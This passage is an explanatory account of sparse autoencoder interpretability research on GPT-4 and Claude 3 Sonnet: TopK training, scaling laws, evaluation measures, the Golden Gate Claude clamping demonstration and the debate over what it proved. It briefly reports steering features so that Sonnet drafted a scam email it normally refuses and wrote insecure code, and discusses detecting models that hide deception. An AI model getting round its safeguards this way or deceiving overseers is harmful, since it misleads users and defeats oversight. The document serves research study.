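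With TopK, researchers don't have to tune λ. A researcher who wants 32 active features per token sets k to 32, and can then compare two dictionaries at the same sparsity. TopK also removes weak activations, which in Sonnet had often been irrelevant to the feature's name. With 32,768 features, TopK reconstructed better than the ordinary L1 design and about as well as Gated SAEs, another design meant to fix shrinkage. Its lead over the L1 design grew with the size of the dictionary.

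The drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, whether it is a comma or a word central to an argument. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal. An SAE trained at one k also reconstructs badly if it later uses many more features per token. In the comments on the paper's forum post, also titled *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the advice from OpenAI's side was to train several autoencoders, because nobody yet knew which k gave the most interpretable features.

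### Keeping features alive

Under TopK, training improves a feature only on tokens where it fires, so a feature that never makes the top k stays dead. Without measures to prevent this, up to 90% of the features died when OpenAI trained a dictionary of 2 million features on GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model than GPT-4.

Two changes prevented most of this. First, the team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature's encoder pattern started parallel to its decoder direction. Each feature therefore began training by responding to the same direction that it added to the reconstruction, although training could later move the two apart.

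The other change is an auxiliary loss, called AuxK. The training code flags dead features as it runs. On each token it computes the error that the main reconstruction leaves, e = x − x̂, and uses the flagged features that respond most strongly, typically 512 of them, to build an estimate ê of that error. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

so training pulls dead features towards whatever the live ones are missing. This adds about 10% to the cost of training.

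Only 7% of the features in the 16-million-feature dictionary were dead. That left roughly 15 million live features, more than the 12 million in Anthropic's dictionary, which was twice the size. Anthropic had described the same initialization in its April notes, yet most of the features in its largest dictionary were dead. This suggests that the auxiliary loss matters more than the initialization at this scale, though the two recipes also differ in other ways.

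### The run on GPT-4

The team took activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that it would be specialised for predicting the next token. They trained the autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, in passages of 64 tokens.

Much of the work was engineering. The team split the largest autoencoder into 512 parts to spread it across processors. They also wrote code that skips multiplications by zero, which make up nearly all of the decoder's arithmetic when only a few of 16 million features are active. In theory this saves up to five-sixths of the compute. The encoder can't take the same shortcut because it must calculate every feature's match with x before selecting the k largest.

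OpenAI's researchers did not train this autoencoder to convergence, the point at which more data stops helping, and attributed this to compute constraints. Kahn reported that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips, but neither account links those refusals to this run.

The short passages are another limitation. Gao's team conceded that 64 tokens may be too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They also found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the model is representing more information by then. The error on a long document would therefore probably be higher than the published figures.

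### A scaling law with a floor

The team measured normalised error, meaning the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0.30 means that the SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. For GPT-4 autoencoders trained to convergence, with n features of which k are active, they fitted

L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ ln k + βₙ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

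with α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain n at all, so it is a floor.

With k = 32, ln k is 3.47 and the formula reduces to about 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20. The table gives the formula's results for two dictionary sizes and two values of k.

| Active features (k) | Dictionary size (n) | Part that shrinks with n | Floor | Total error |
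|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2²⁰ (1 million) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 32 | 2²⁴ (17 million) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 2²⁰ (1 million) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 128 | 2²⁴ (17 million) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

A dictionary 16 times as large lowers the error at k = 32 from 0.36 to 0.30. Gao's team found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features, so 16 times as many features need about 6 times as many tokens and nearly 100 times the compute. Halving the 0.10 of error that more features could still remove would take another 71-fold increase, to about 1.2 billion features, and would leave a total error of 0.25. Letting 128 features fire instead of 32 lowers the error more than the 16-fold larger dictionary does, but then a person has four times as many features to read on each token.

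These figures are extrapolations from a fit to dictionaries with roughly ten thousand to a few hundred thousand features. The 16-million-feature run can't confirm the prediction because it stopped before convergence.

The error floor surprised the team, because a large enough SAE could in principle reconstruct anything, if only by giving every possible activation its own feature. But the formula fitted much better with a floor. They guessed that some parts of the activations are neatly structured and others are close to noise. In a test on GPT-2 small, error fell as a power of dictionary size, with an exponent of about −0.26. On random noise with the same number of dimensions, the exponent was −0.04, meaning that a bigger dictionary hardly helped.

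If the floor is real, any dictionary trained this way with 32 active features will leave about a fifth of the variance in GPT-4's activations at this layer unexplained. Nobody could then treat the dictionary as a complete list of what the model represents, which was the original hope. The height of the floor is uncertain, though. The team also fitted error against training compute and got 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084), where C is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. That fit puts the floor at 0.09, while the joint law puts it between 0.16 and 0.20 for every k that the team plotted. Even on the fit with the lower floor, an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining (C = 1) would leave an error of about 0.15.

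Later research on Google's open Gemma 2 models supports the existence of the error floor. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the reconstruction error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. In the middle layers, the second part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude at the same sparsity. New SAEs trained on that part alone reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable features, so it probably doesn't consist mainly of rare concepts that a bigger dictionary would capture.

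The constants may also apply only to the layer and model they were fitted on. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the law to 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The benefit of a larger dictionary varied from layer to layer with the geometry of the activations. In their experiments on synthetic data, the largest dictionaries they trained left more error when the data lay on more strongly curved surfaces. This would make sense if some of what a model represents lies along curves, because a few straight directions can only approximate a curve.

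Gao and colleagues compared models from the GPT-4 family and found that the larger ones needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and that adding features reduced their error less. A recipe that works for one production model will therefore need more features to work equally well on a larger successor.

### Two ways to report the same loss

An SAE can have low reconstruction error without being useful. A dictionary with a separate feature for every possible activation would have no error, but a reader would learn nothing from it. The team therefore judged its SAEs on four other measures.

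The first, downstream loss, measures how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. At a fixed sparsity, downstream loss improved smoothly as reconstruction error fell. At the same reconstruction error, TopK also worsened the model's predictions less than the older designs.

The 16-million-feature SAE scored 98.2% on the usual scale, called loss recovered. GPT-4 running on its reconstructions also predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Both figures describe one measured loss, and the difference lies in what each compares it with. Loss recovered is

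(loss with the activations set to zero − loss with the SAE) ÷ (loss with the activations set to zero − original loss)

Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed so far, which raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that the original loss is 2.0 and zeroing the stream raises it to 12.0. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18, but a much weaker model with a loss of 3.0 would still score 90%.

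Language models' loss falls so slowly with compute that a developer might need ten times as much compute to reverse an increase of 0.18. Gao's team therefore preferred to report the compute figure. It is more informative about a commercial model, where small differences in loss separate one generation from the next. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) uses it as its example of how much inserting an SAE degrades a model. The figure does not mean that the SAE explains 10% of GPT-4, and it is hard for outsiders to calculate because they would need a series of smaller models trained in the same way.

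### Three tests of the features

Downstream loss doesn't measure whether a person can understand the features. The second measure, probe loss, comes closer by checking for concepts that a good dictionary should contain. The team collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text is in German or whether a person is an athlete. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every feature separately and kept the best result, so a good score means that a single feature tracks the concept.

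On GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally scored better. On GPT-4, the scores improved throughout training, even though the SAE was trained without labels. In the largest dictionary, the relevant features began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. The SAEs scored better than individual numbers from the residual stream, but that is a low bar because there was little reason to expect any one of those numbers to match a concept. The team called the measure noisy and acknowledged that it depends on their assumptions about which features are natural.

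The third measure was whether a simple explanation predicts when a feature fires. Earlier automated scores favored explanations that were too broad. For example, one feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "fires on 'stop'" scored highly because it covered every case where the feature fired, and the score gave too little weight to cases where the feature didn't fire. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

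Using GPT-4 to measure both kinds of mistake was too expensive, so the team used a program that describes a feature as a set of short word patterns with blanks. The program finds the shortest run of tokens that still activates the feature, then tests which tokens can be swapped out. On GPT-2 small, these patterns worked best for SAEs with many features in total and few active at once. The share of true activations they caught was over 1.5 times as high in TopK SAEs as in the older kind, with only slightly more false positives.

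However, word patterns can't express much. When the researchers ran GPT-2 on activations predicted from the patterns instead of its real activations, it did better than a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. But most of what the SAE had reconstructed remained unexplained, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) noted in the version they published at ICLR.

The last measure, ablation sparsity, is based on the idea that if a model's computations are sparse, removing one natural feature should affect only a few of its predictions. The team switched off features one at a time in GPT-2 small and recorded the change in the score of every word in the vocabulary, over 16 tokens. They then squared the sum of the absolute changes and divided it by the sum of the squared changes. The result is 1 if only one score changes, and the total number of scores if they all change equally.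 As a share of that total, the result was 10–14% for SAE features and 60% for single numbers from the residual stream, which is close to the 64% expected of random changes.

All these measures generally improved as the dictionary grew, which is the paper's best evidence that larger SAEs are better at more than reconstruction. Raising k, which lets more features fire, made the word-pattern explanations worse but improved probe loss and ablation sparsity until k approached the number of dimensions in the residual stream. So the measures did not settle how to balance accuracy against sparsity, a problem that had troubled Anthropic's team. The results for explanations and ablation came from GPT-2 small, so they are only indirect evidence about the features in GPT-4.

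### How interpretable the GPT-4 features were

The team found GPT-4 features that were easy to recognise and more complex than those in GPT-2. Some fired on the same concept in several languages, and others on technical ideas such as algebraic rings. One feature that OpenAI displayed responds to descriptions of things as flawed, including a programmer's remark that every real system has warts.

Selected examples and a feature's strongest activations make a dictionary look more interpretable than it is. When the researchers looked at randomly drawn activations, they judged that a large fraction were "not yet adequately monosemantic", especially in GPT-4. OpenAI's public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), describes many features as hard to interpret, with some firing in no clear pattern and others firing on text unrelated to their usual concept. It adds that the company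 had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

Neither document says what percentage of the GPT-4 features are interpretable, so a reader can't tell how many of the 16 million are usable. Gao and colleagues kept the admission word for word in the 2025 version. They believed that better techniques, more features and more training data might solve the problem. OpenAI estimated that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might require billions or trillions of features, and expected this to be difficult even with the new methods.

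## Golden Gate Claude and the publicity around the paper

Most of the public attention went to one of these millions of features, which came from Anthropic's largest dictionary and had an obvious meaning. On 23 May 2024, two days after the Sonnet paper and two weeks before OpenAI's, Anthropic put online a version of Claude that turned almost every conversation to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic made this version by clamping that feature, as its researchers had already done with the code-error feature.

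### How clamping works

Templeton and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix. In the notation used so far, it has five steps:

1. Run the model up to the middle layer and take the activation x.
2. Run the SAE on x to get the reconstruction x̂, and subtract to find the error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change the chosen feature's activation from its actual value f to a fixed value c, leave the other features alone, and compute the reconstruction again.
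4. Add e back, and run the later layers on the result, x′.
5. Do the same for every token, in the prompt and in the reply.

The decoder just adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, so changing one activation from f to c adds (c − f)d to the reconstruction, where d is that feature's direction, and nothing else changes:

x′ = x̂ + (c − f)d + e = x + (c − f)d

The five-feature SAE from the French recipe example illustrates this. Suppose the model produces (1.50, 0.20) on another word of the recipe. The French feature fires at 1.19, the cooking feature at 0.35, and the other three don't fire. A researcher clamps the law feature, whose direction is (−0.81, 0.59), at 3.

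| Quantity | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, x | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Reconstruction, x̂ | 1.30 | 0.33 |
| Error, e | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| Reconstruction with law at 3 | −1.13 | 2.10 |
| New activation, x′ | −0.93 | 1.97 |

The formula gives the same answer in one step. The law feature was inactive, so f is 0, and adding 3 × (−0.81, 0.59) = (−2.43, 1.77) to x gives (−0.93, 1.97). Clamping adds this same vector on every token where the law feature is inactive, but only 2 × (−0.81, 0.59) where its activation is already 1.

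The bridge feature is inactive on nearly all text, so clamping it amounts to adding the same vector to the residual stream on almost every token, much like using an ordinary steering vector.

Adding the error back in step 4 ensures that any change in the model's behavior comes from changing the feature. The SAE left up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's activations unexplained, so a model that ran on the reconstruction alone would behave differently even if no feature were changed. With the error restored, setting c equal to f leaves the model exactly as it was.

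### The bridge feature at ten times its maximum

Anthropic labels the feature 34M/31164353, meaning number 31,164,353 in the 34M dictionary. It is the most active feature on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. According to Anthropic's announcement, features with nearby directions include ones for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors, the governor of California and the film *Vertigo*.

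For the paper, the researchers clamped the feature at ten times the highest activation it had reached on the SAE's training data, then asked Sonnet about its physical form. Sonnet normally replies that it is an AI model and has none, but with the feature clamped it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described the bridge as its body.

No ordinary text would activate the feature that strongly. Templeton's team found that they typically had to set features outside their normal range to get interesting results, and suspected this was because they were changing one feature at a time. In ordinary text, a feature tends to fire along with several related ones, as in the five-feature example above, so one raised alone may have to be raised further to have the same effect.

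Clamping a feature at about 100 times its maximum activation, in either direction, typically made Sonnet produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The researchers mostly worked between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and the strength they needed varied from feature to feature. When they clamped a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having produced it, which the team found unnerving.

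### The public version

Anthropic opened the demonstration to the public with the post *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), which is labeled "Product". Visitors to claude.ai could click a small picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and talk to the altered model. If asked how to spend $10, it would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

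Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, recorded the model's replies to two requests from a user. Its first suggested name for a pet pelican was "Golden Gate", in honour of the bird's orange colouring and "beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels called for a box of bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater, and one step required a helicopter or hot-air balloon. The clamp had taken over the recipe's content but left its form largely intact, with an ingredients list, numbered steps and a cheerful closing line. A notice on the page told users not to expect reasonable answers.

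Anthropic withdrew the model after 24 hours. Its post did not state the multiple used for the clamp, so the public version may have used a different strength from the factor of ten in the paper's example.

The post stresses that nobody had told Claude to play a part. Anthropic had not added a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) or retrained the model on text about the bridge. This is accurate, but users could not check it, because a model instructed to mention the bridge in every answer would do the same. The public had to rely on the paper for evidence of how Anthropic made the change.

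Some people who tried the model came away worried. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) called the behaviour fascinating, but raised concerns about what bad actors might do with the technique and asked readers to imagine a model steered to favour a politician. Anthropic's paper contains a milder case of misuse, in which Sonnet drafted a scam email asking for $1,000,000, a request it is normally trained to refuse, after a scam-email feature was set to ten times its maximum. Anthropic responded to this kind of concern in its announcement, saying that ordinary users cannot reach the model's activations and that anyone with a copy of the weights already has simpler ways to remove its safeguards. This answers the worry about outsiders, but it doesn't rule out steering by the company that runs the model.

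### What the demonstration proves

The clamping experiments show that the model uses the bridge feature's direction, which, as with the code-error feature, can't be established just by knowing which text activates it. When Anthropic added that direction to the residual stream, the later layers produced text about the bridge, even in conversations about pelicans and pretzels. The experiments also tested the feature's name. The researchers had named the feature after the text that activates it and then changed it on text that does not, so if the name had been wrong, the model would probably have talked about something else.

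Anthropic's announcement draws a stronger conclusion, that the features are probably a faithful part of how Claude represents the world and how it uses those representations. Clamping the bridge feature at ten times its maximum is weak support for the claim about use, because it shows how the later layers respond to an activation they never receive in practice. Ablation, or switching the feature off, could test whether Sonnet relies on it at its usual strength, such as when a tourist asks for directions. Templeton's team ablated features on the Kobe Bryant prompt but report no such test for the bridge.

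A large clamp can also disturb other features unintentionally. In the toy example, running the encoder on the new activation, (−0.93, 1.97), gives zero for French, down from 1.19, and 1.27 for cooking, up from 0.35. The toy example exaggerates the problem because its five directions share only two dimensions. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are close to perpendicular, so the side effects are much smaller, but they still grow in proportion to the clamp. Anthropic's post calls the intervention a "precise, surgical change". This fairly describes the edit, which alters one number in the SAE's code for each token, but the consequences may be less precise.

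The demonstration also provides no evidence about the rest of the dictionary. The formula for x′ contains only the clamped feature's activation and direction, because the other 34 million features cancel out, along with everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Golden Gate Claude would therefore have behaved the same way if every other feature had been meaningless. The dictionary still had no feature for about 40% of London boroughs, and there was still no figure for how often clamping works on a randomly chosen feature.

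### An Eiffel Tower version of Llama

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Sonnet, so researchers later tried to build an Eiffel Tower version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model with 32 layers. They used an SAE that others had already trained and found one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15, near the middle of the model. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

Multiples of five to ten, like those in Anthropic's paper, would have meant strengths between about 24 and 48, but almost everything above 20 produced gibberish. Below 20, the right strength depended on the question. At a strength of 8, Llama answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, and at 11 its answer became repetitive. When the researchers asked it for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and the tower appeared in the answer at 11. No single setting suited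 both prompts, whereas Anthropic had found one that worked well enough to release publicly for a day.

The researchers then searched for the best compromise. They had another language model score each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The best strength was about twice the feature's maximum, which came to roughly half the typical length of an activation vector in that layer. Over 400 prompts the average scores were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. (Simply telling Llama to mention the tower worked far better on all three.)

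The first trials had added a fixed amount of the feature's direction. Clamping the feature instead, as Anthropic had done, produced more references to the tower without making the text worse. Penalizing repeated words and sampling less randomly made the text more fluent.

Anthropic's explanation for the large multiples is that a single feature needs extra force when the features that usually activate with it are missing. If so, raising several related features together should work better. The Llama researchers tried this with eight Eiffel Tower features from four layers and found only a marginal gain. That result doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because the eight features may have been near-duplicates rather than features that usually activate together, and the scores were so noisy that the search could have missed the best combination.

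It is unclear why Sonnet could tolerate steering at ten times the bridge feature's maximum. Larger models may tolerate steering better, or the bridge feature may have been unusually well suited to it. The same multiple may also amount to weaker steering in Sonnet than in Llama. In Llama's layer 15, a typical activation vector has a length of very roughly 15, so ten times the tower feature's maximum is about three times as long as the activation it is added to. The bridge feature's maximum may be a smaller fraction of Sonnet's activations. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check this.

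### The press in May 2024

The press covered the bridge feature before the public could talk to Golden Gate Claude. On the day the paper came out, VentureBeat based its headline on the "physical form" reply. The same day, Levy (2024) centered the *Wired* article *AI Is a Black Box* on Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability research. Perrigo (2024) interviewed Olah and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the *Time* article *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*. The *Time* article is marked 3 pm universal time and the *Wired* article 11 am, which is the same time if *Wired* was using New York time. Anthropic had probably briefed both magazines in advance and agreed on a publication time with them.

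*The New York Times* ran a report by its technology columnist, which newspapers in other countries reprinted. Roose's *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024) had the most restrained headline of the group, and AIwire's *Anthropic Breaks Open the Black Box* (2024) had the least restrained. Ten days after the paper, Hard Fork, the *Times* podcast that Roose hosts with Casey Newton, devoted a segment to the work. The episode, *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), advertised the bridge experiment as a major breakthrough in understanding language models.

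| Coverage | Corresponding caution in the paper |
|---|---|
| Perrigo's headline: a discovery "could change" the fact that nobody knows how AI works | The features come from one layer, and the team thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set |
| AIwire's headline: the black box is broken open | Features alone do not reveal the circuits that connect them |
| Hard Fork's description: the bridge experiment is a major breakthrough | The team had no sure way to judge whether a dictionary was good |
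| Roose's headline: "a little less mysterious" | None needed |

The coverage was more careful than its headlines suggest. Time's article says that Anthropic had found nowhere near all of Claude's features, that finding them all would take more computing power than training Claude had, and that nobody yet knew whether manipulating them could reliably make a model safer. In Deccan Herald's reprint of Roose's article, Olah warns that interpretability was far from solved and that the largest models probably contain billions of features. The article adds that even a complete list would not explain how a model works.

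Neither article told readers that the SAE's quality was uncertain. They don't mention the variance it failed to explain, the weak activations that often had little to do with a feature's name, or the lack of any agreed measure of success. These problems are harder to convey than a shortage of features, but they matter more because a larger budget would not necessarily fix them.

Coverage also stated some details more strongly than the paper did. In the Hard Fork (2024) interview, Roose said that Anthropic had identified about 10 million features corresponding to "real concepts that we can understand". The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, but Anthropic had tested only small samples for interpretability and never claimed that all the features were interpretable.

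*Time* reported that the researchers got Claude to write harmless code by suppressing an "unsafe code" feature. In the paper, they instead turned this feature up to five times its maximum, and Sonnet wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security hole. The harmless program came from unmodified Sonnet. Making a well-behaved model misbehave shows that a feature has an effect, but a safeguard would have to stop a model from misbehaving, and the paper offers much less evidence of that.

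Anthropic's researchers were more hopeful in interviews than in the paper. Olah told *Time* that interpretability had long been an isolated field whose connection to AI safety seemed distant, but that this was no longer true. In the paper, he and his co-authors wrote that their work had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. The two views are compatible, since Olah was talking about the direction of the field, but a reader of *Time* would hardly guess how early the evidence was.

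On the podcast, Josh Batson, another of the paper's authors, compared the inside of a model to a box of flashing green lights in which the team had learned to recognise patterns. Roose asked about the feature for ghosts and souls that fires when someone asks Claude what is going on in its head, and joked that Claude must be possessed. Batson suggested that Claude might know it is some kind of immaterial being. The team had warned in print against reading self-awareness into such features.

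### Anthropic's communications work

Much of the optimism started with Anthropic. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, its announcement, twice describes the work as the first detailed look inside a modern production model, and *VentureBeat* repeated the phrase. That claim makes a better headline than the caveats at the end of the same announcement, where Anthropic acknowledges that the work "has really just begun" and that it still has to show that the safety-relevant features can improve safety.

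The researchers use the paper's acknowledgements to thank the communications team, particularly Stuart Ritchie, for supporting public scientific communication of the work. Ritchie also reviewed the draft. They thank the policy team, especially Liane Lovitt, for help in writing a two-page summary for policymakers, which is presumably the "Policy Memo" linked in the announcement.

Reporters worked from short summaries of this kind. Gizmodo quoted an Anthropic memo on the findings. *Time* quoted a company summary, including the suggestion that manipulating features might offer a promising route to safer models. The only outside expert in Roose's article, Jacob Andreas of MIT, had reviewed a summary of the research. He called the work a hopeful sign that interpretability might be possible at large scale. That is a reasonable verdict, but it wasn't an independent check of the experiments. There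 was hardly time for one on the day of publication, and outsiders had no access to Sonnet's activations.

This kind of publicity is normal for a company announcing research and doesn't affect whether the results are correct, but it helps explain why the bridge became the best-known result. People could understand the experiment without mathematics, anyone could try it, and its failures were funny. Roose said in his interview with Batson that the bridge feature had got all the attention.

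Anthropic later used the demonstration in *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet for business customers. It presents Golden Gate Claude as a hint of a future in which users have much greater ability to steer AI models. Anthropic also tells companies in regulated industries that interpretability techniques promise an audit trail of how a model arrived at a particular output. It acknowledges that the research is at an early stage and that the techniques need much more work before they are practical. An audit trail would have to trace each step of a decision, but clamping one feature in the middle layer shows only the effect on the output.

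## Three views of what the 2024 results established

Few people dispute that Anthropic and OpenAI found understandable features in commercial models, but views differ on what follows from that. Anthropic's researchers and its chief executive thought that the method had passed its hardest test and deserved more investment. Critics replied that people were accepting memorable examples and Anthropic's reputation in place of proof that the method was useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, decided that they had been a reasonable bet but that too much of the field had worked on them.

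### The case that scale was the open question

Templeton and colleagues thought the method's other merits mattered little until someone had tried it at scale. The trial succeeded, though it could have failed. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticizes how the team named its features, but puts the success on a production-scale model first in a list ordered roughly by importance.

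The team also argued that an SAE requires its extra compute only once, and that finding a relevant feature in the finished dictionary typically takes one prompt or a few. A dictionary is therefore more efficient than separate probes for someone with thousands of concerns, though not for someone with only one, and each new model needs a new dictionary. In a few case studies, the team built probe directions from the same handful of examples they had used to find a feature. The features mostly worked better, but the team left open whether this was "a compelling advantage in practice".

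Another argument was that people often look for the wrong thing. Templeton's team cited a dispute over Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers had trained on the board game Othello. Those researchers first looked for a record of whether each square held a black or a white piece. The model turned out to record whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Templeton's team pointed out that an SAE would not have started from the mistaken assumption. That's true, but an SAE might not have found the right answer either. The paper also cites work on Othello-GPT among studies of whether SAEs miss features that people expect them to learn.

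The team's largest hope was that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", an independent check on whether a model that behaves well in training will behave well after release. Such a check has to work on inputs unlike the ones the SAE learned from. The team was encouraged that features responded to images, and that some responded both to discussion of a concept and to instances of it. The security-hole feature, for example, fired on essays about vulnerabilities and on vulnerable code. If this holds generally, an SAE trained on text that only discusses a danger might still detect real instances of it. The team called these observations very preliminary.

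In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei used this line of thought to argue for spending more on interpretability. He argued that developers can't reliably detect deception by watching what a model does, because a deceptive model would hide it. They therefore need to learn how to look inside models before those models become overwhelmingly powerful. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. His goal was a kind of MRI scan for AI that would detect tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would be very wary of training a model directly on the scan's results, since that would destroy the scan's value as an independent check.

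Amodei would bet strongly on having such a scan within 5 to 10 years, while Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. In the essay, he urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He adds that Anthropic would try to use its interpretability work for commercial advantage, and that competitors who disliked the idea should invest too. Anthropic therefore had a business interest in the field he was promoting, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

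SAEs have an important but limited place in this case. Amodei counted the "over 30 million" features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a figure that must include dead ones, as a significant step forward. But Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The confidence that success was near came especially from newer work. Some of this work was on circuits, groups of connected features that show steps in a model's reasoning. The rest was an exercise in which several teams, some of them using interpretability tools, found a flaw that Anthropic had deliberately put into a model. Amodei also conceded that "there's still a gap from abstract theory to practical value", and opposed making companies scan their models by law, because it wasn't clear what such a law should require.

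The claim about scale is the strongest part of this view, but it supports only part of what Amodei concludes from it. A method that scales may still not be useful, and the Sonnet paper does not settle whether this one is.

### The case that examples took the place of proof

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the Sonnet paper, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do. Casper scored them the day the paper came out in *EIS XIII* (2024), part of a series on whether interpretability is useful to engineers.

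| Prediction | Probability | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People judge by eye whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| 2. Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| 3. A hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4. Fine-tuning a model through its SAE, and beating standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
| 5. Showing that a model run through its SAE does badly on unfamiliar inputs, which could block hidden abilities | 20% | No |
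| 6. Finding and fixing a harmful behavior that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No |
| 7. Finding and fixing a fault that the SAE's training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| 8. Detecting anomalies, such as jailbreaks, by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| 9. Training a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| 10. Making arbitrary edits that nobody chose by looking at features first | 5% | No |

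Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and subtracted p points for each thing it did not do, where p is the probability in the table. The total is 0.26 − 1.00 = −0.74. This equals the paper's three successes minus the 3.74 expected from adding up the probabilities.

Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed expectations, but the score is weak evidence for that. Every item turned out the way Casper had thought more likely. If the last seven items were independent, Casper's own probabilities gave a one-in-three chance that the paper would do none of them.

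The list is more useful as a standard than as a score. Researchers can satisfy the first three items with well-chosen examples. Most of the others, as Casper explained them, require an SAE to do some job at least as well as an existing tool, which Anthropic had not tried to show. The standard was still demanding a year later. In the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, users bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve eight of the ten by late May 2025 on a model about as good as Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June. That result is weak evidence about individual items, since seven successes would also have meant a "no", and the question's creator presumed the outcome after inviting anyone who disagreed to make a case.

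Casper mainly objected to "streetlight" demonstrations, named after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Anthropic's researchers found a feature with a clear meaning and then showed that turning it up had the matching effect. An engineer, by contrast, starts with a behavior that needs changing and has to hope that the dictionary contains a suitable feature. Casper wanted researchers to list edits in advance, attempt them with an SAE, and compare the results with those of fine-tuning, ordinary steering and other editing methods.

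A commenter asked whether Anthropic's steering experiments were already a practical task. Casper, who had counted the work on safety-relevant features towards the third prediction, agreed that the experiments were good but said that nobody could call them competitive without a baseline. Casper also acknowledged that a fair comparison would be hard to design because an SAE needs so much compute up front.

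Casper also criticized how Anthropic presented its work, objecting to broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", which readers could take as a claim about most features when the evidence covered only some. Casper noted that Anthropic did not submit its work to peer review, which might have caught this. Casper was also starting to wonder whether the team's agenda was better explained by "safety washing", meaning work that earns a company credit for safety without making anything safer. One piece of evidence was a policy memo claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI being a black box.

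The replies on this point were effective. One commenter identified the memo as Andreessen Horowitz's and said the error was the venture capital firm's own. On the day the Sonnet paper was published, Olah had told *The New York Times* that many challenges remained, and had claimed only that the one that "seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Casper called these points basically fair but still held that Anthropic's broad claims contributed to such misconceptions. The memo can't have been a response to the Sonnet paper, because Casper was already citing the memo on the day the paper was published. Templeton's team also wrote that it had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, which a team intent on safety washing would be very unlikely to do.

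Another commenter defended the choice of experiment, arguing that the scaling result was valuable because the method could have worked better or worse on larger models, and that independent researchers could run the robustness tests later but could not run the scaling experiment. The commenter would have been more inclined to side with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on those tests within a year. Even Casper's *EIS XIII* praises the paper's "brilliant experiments" and allows that SAEs may well provide useful clues about models.

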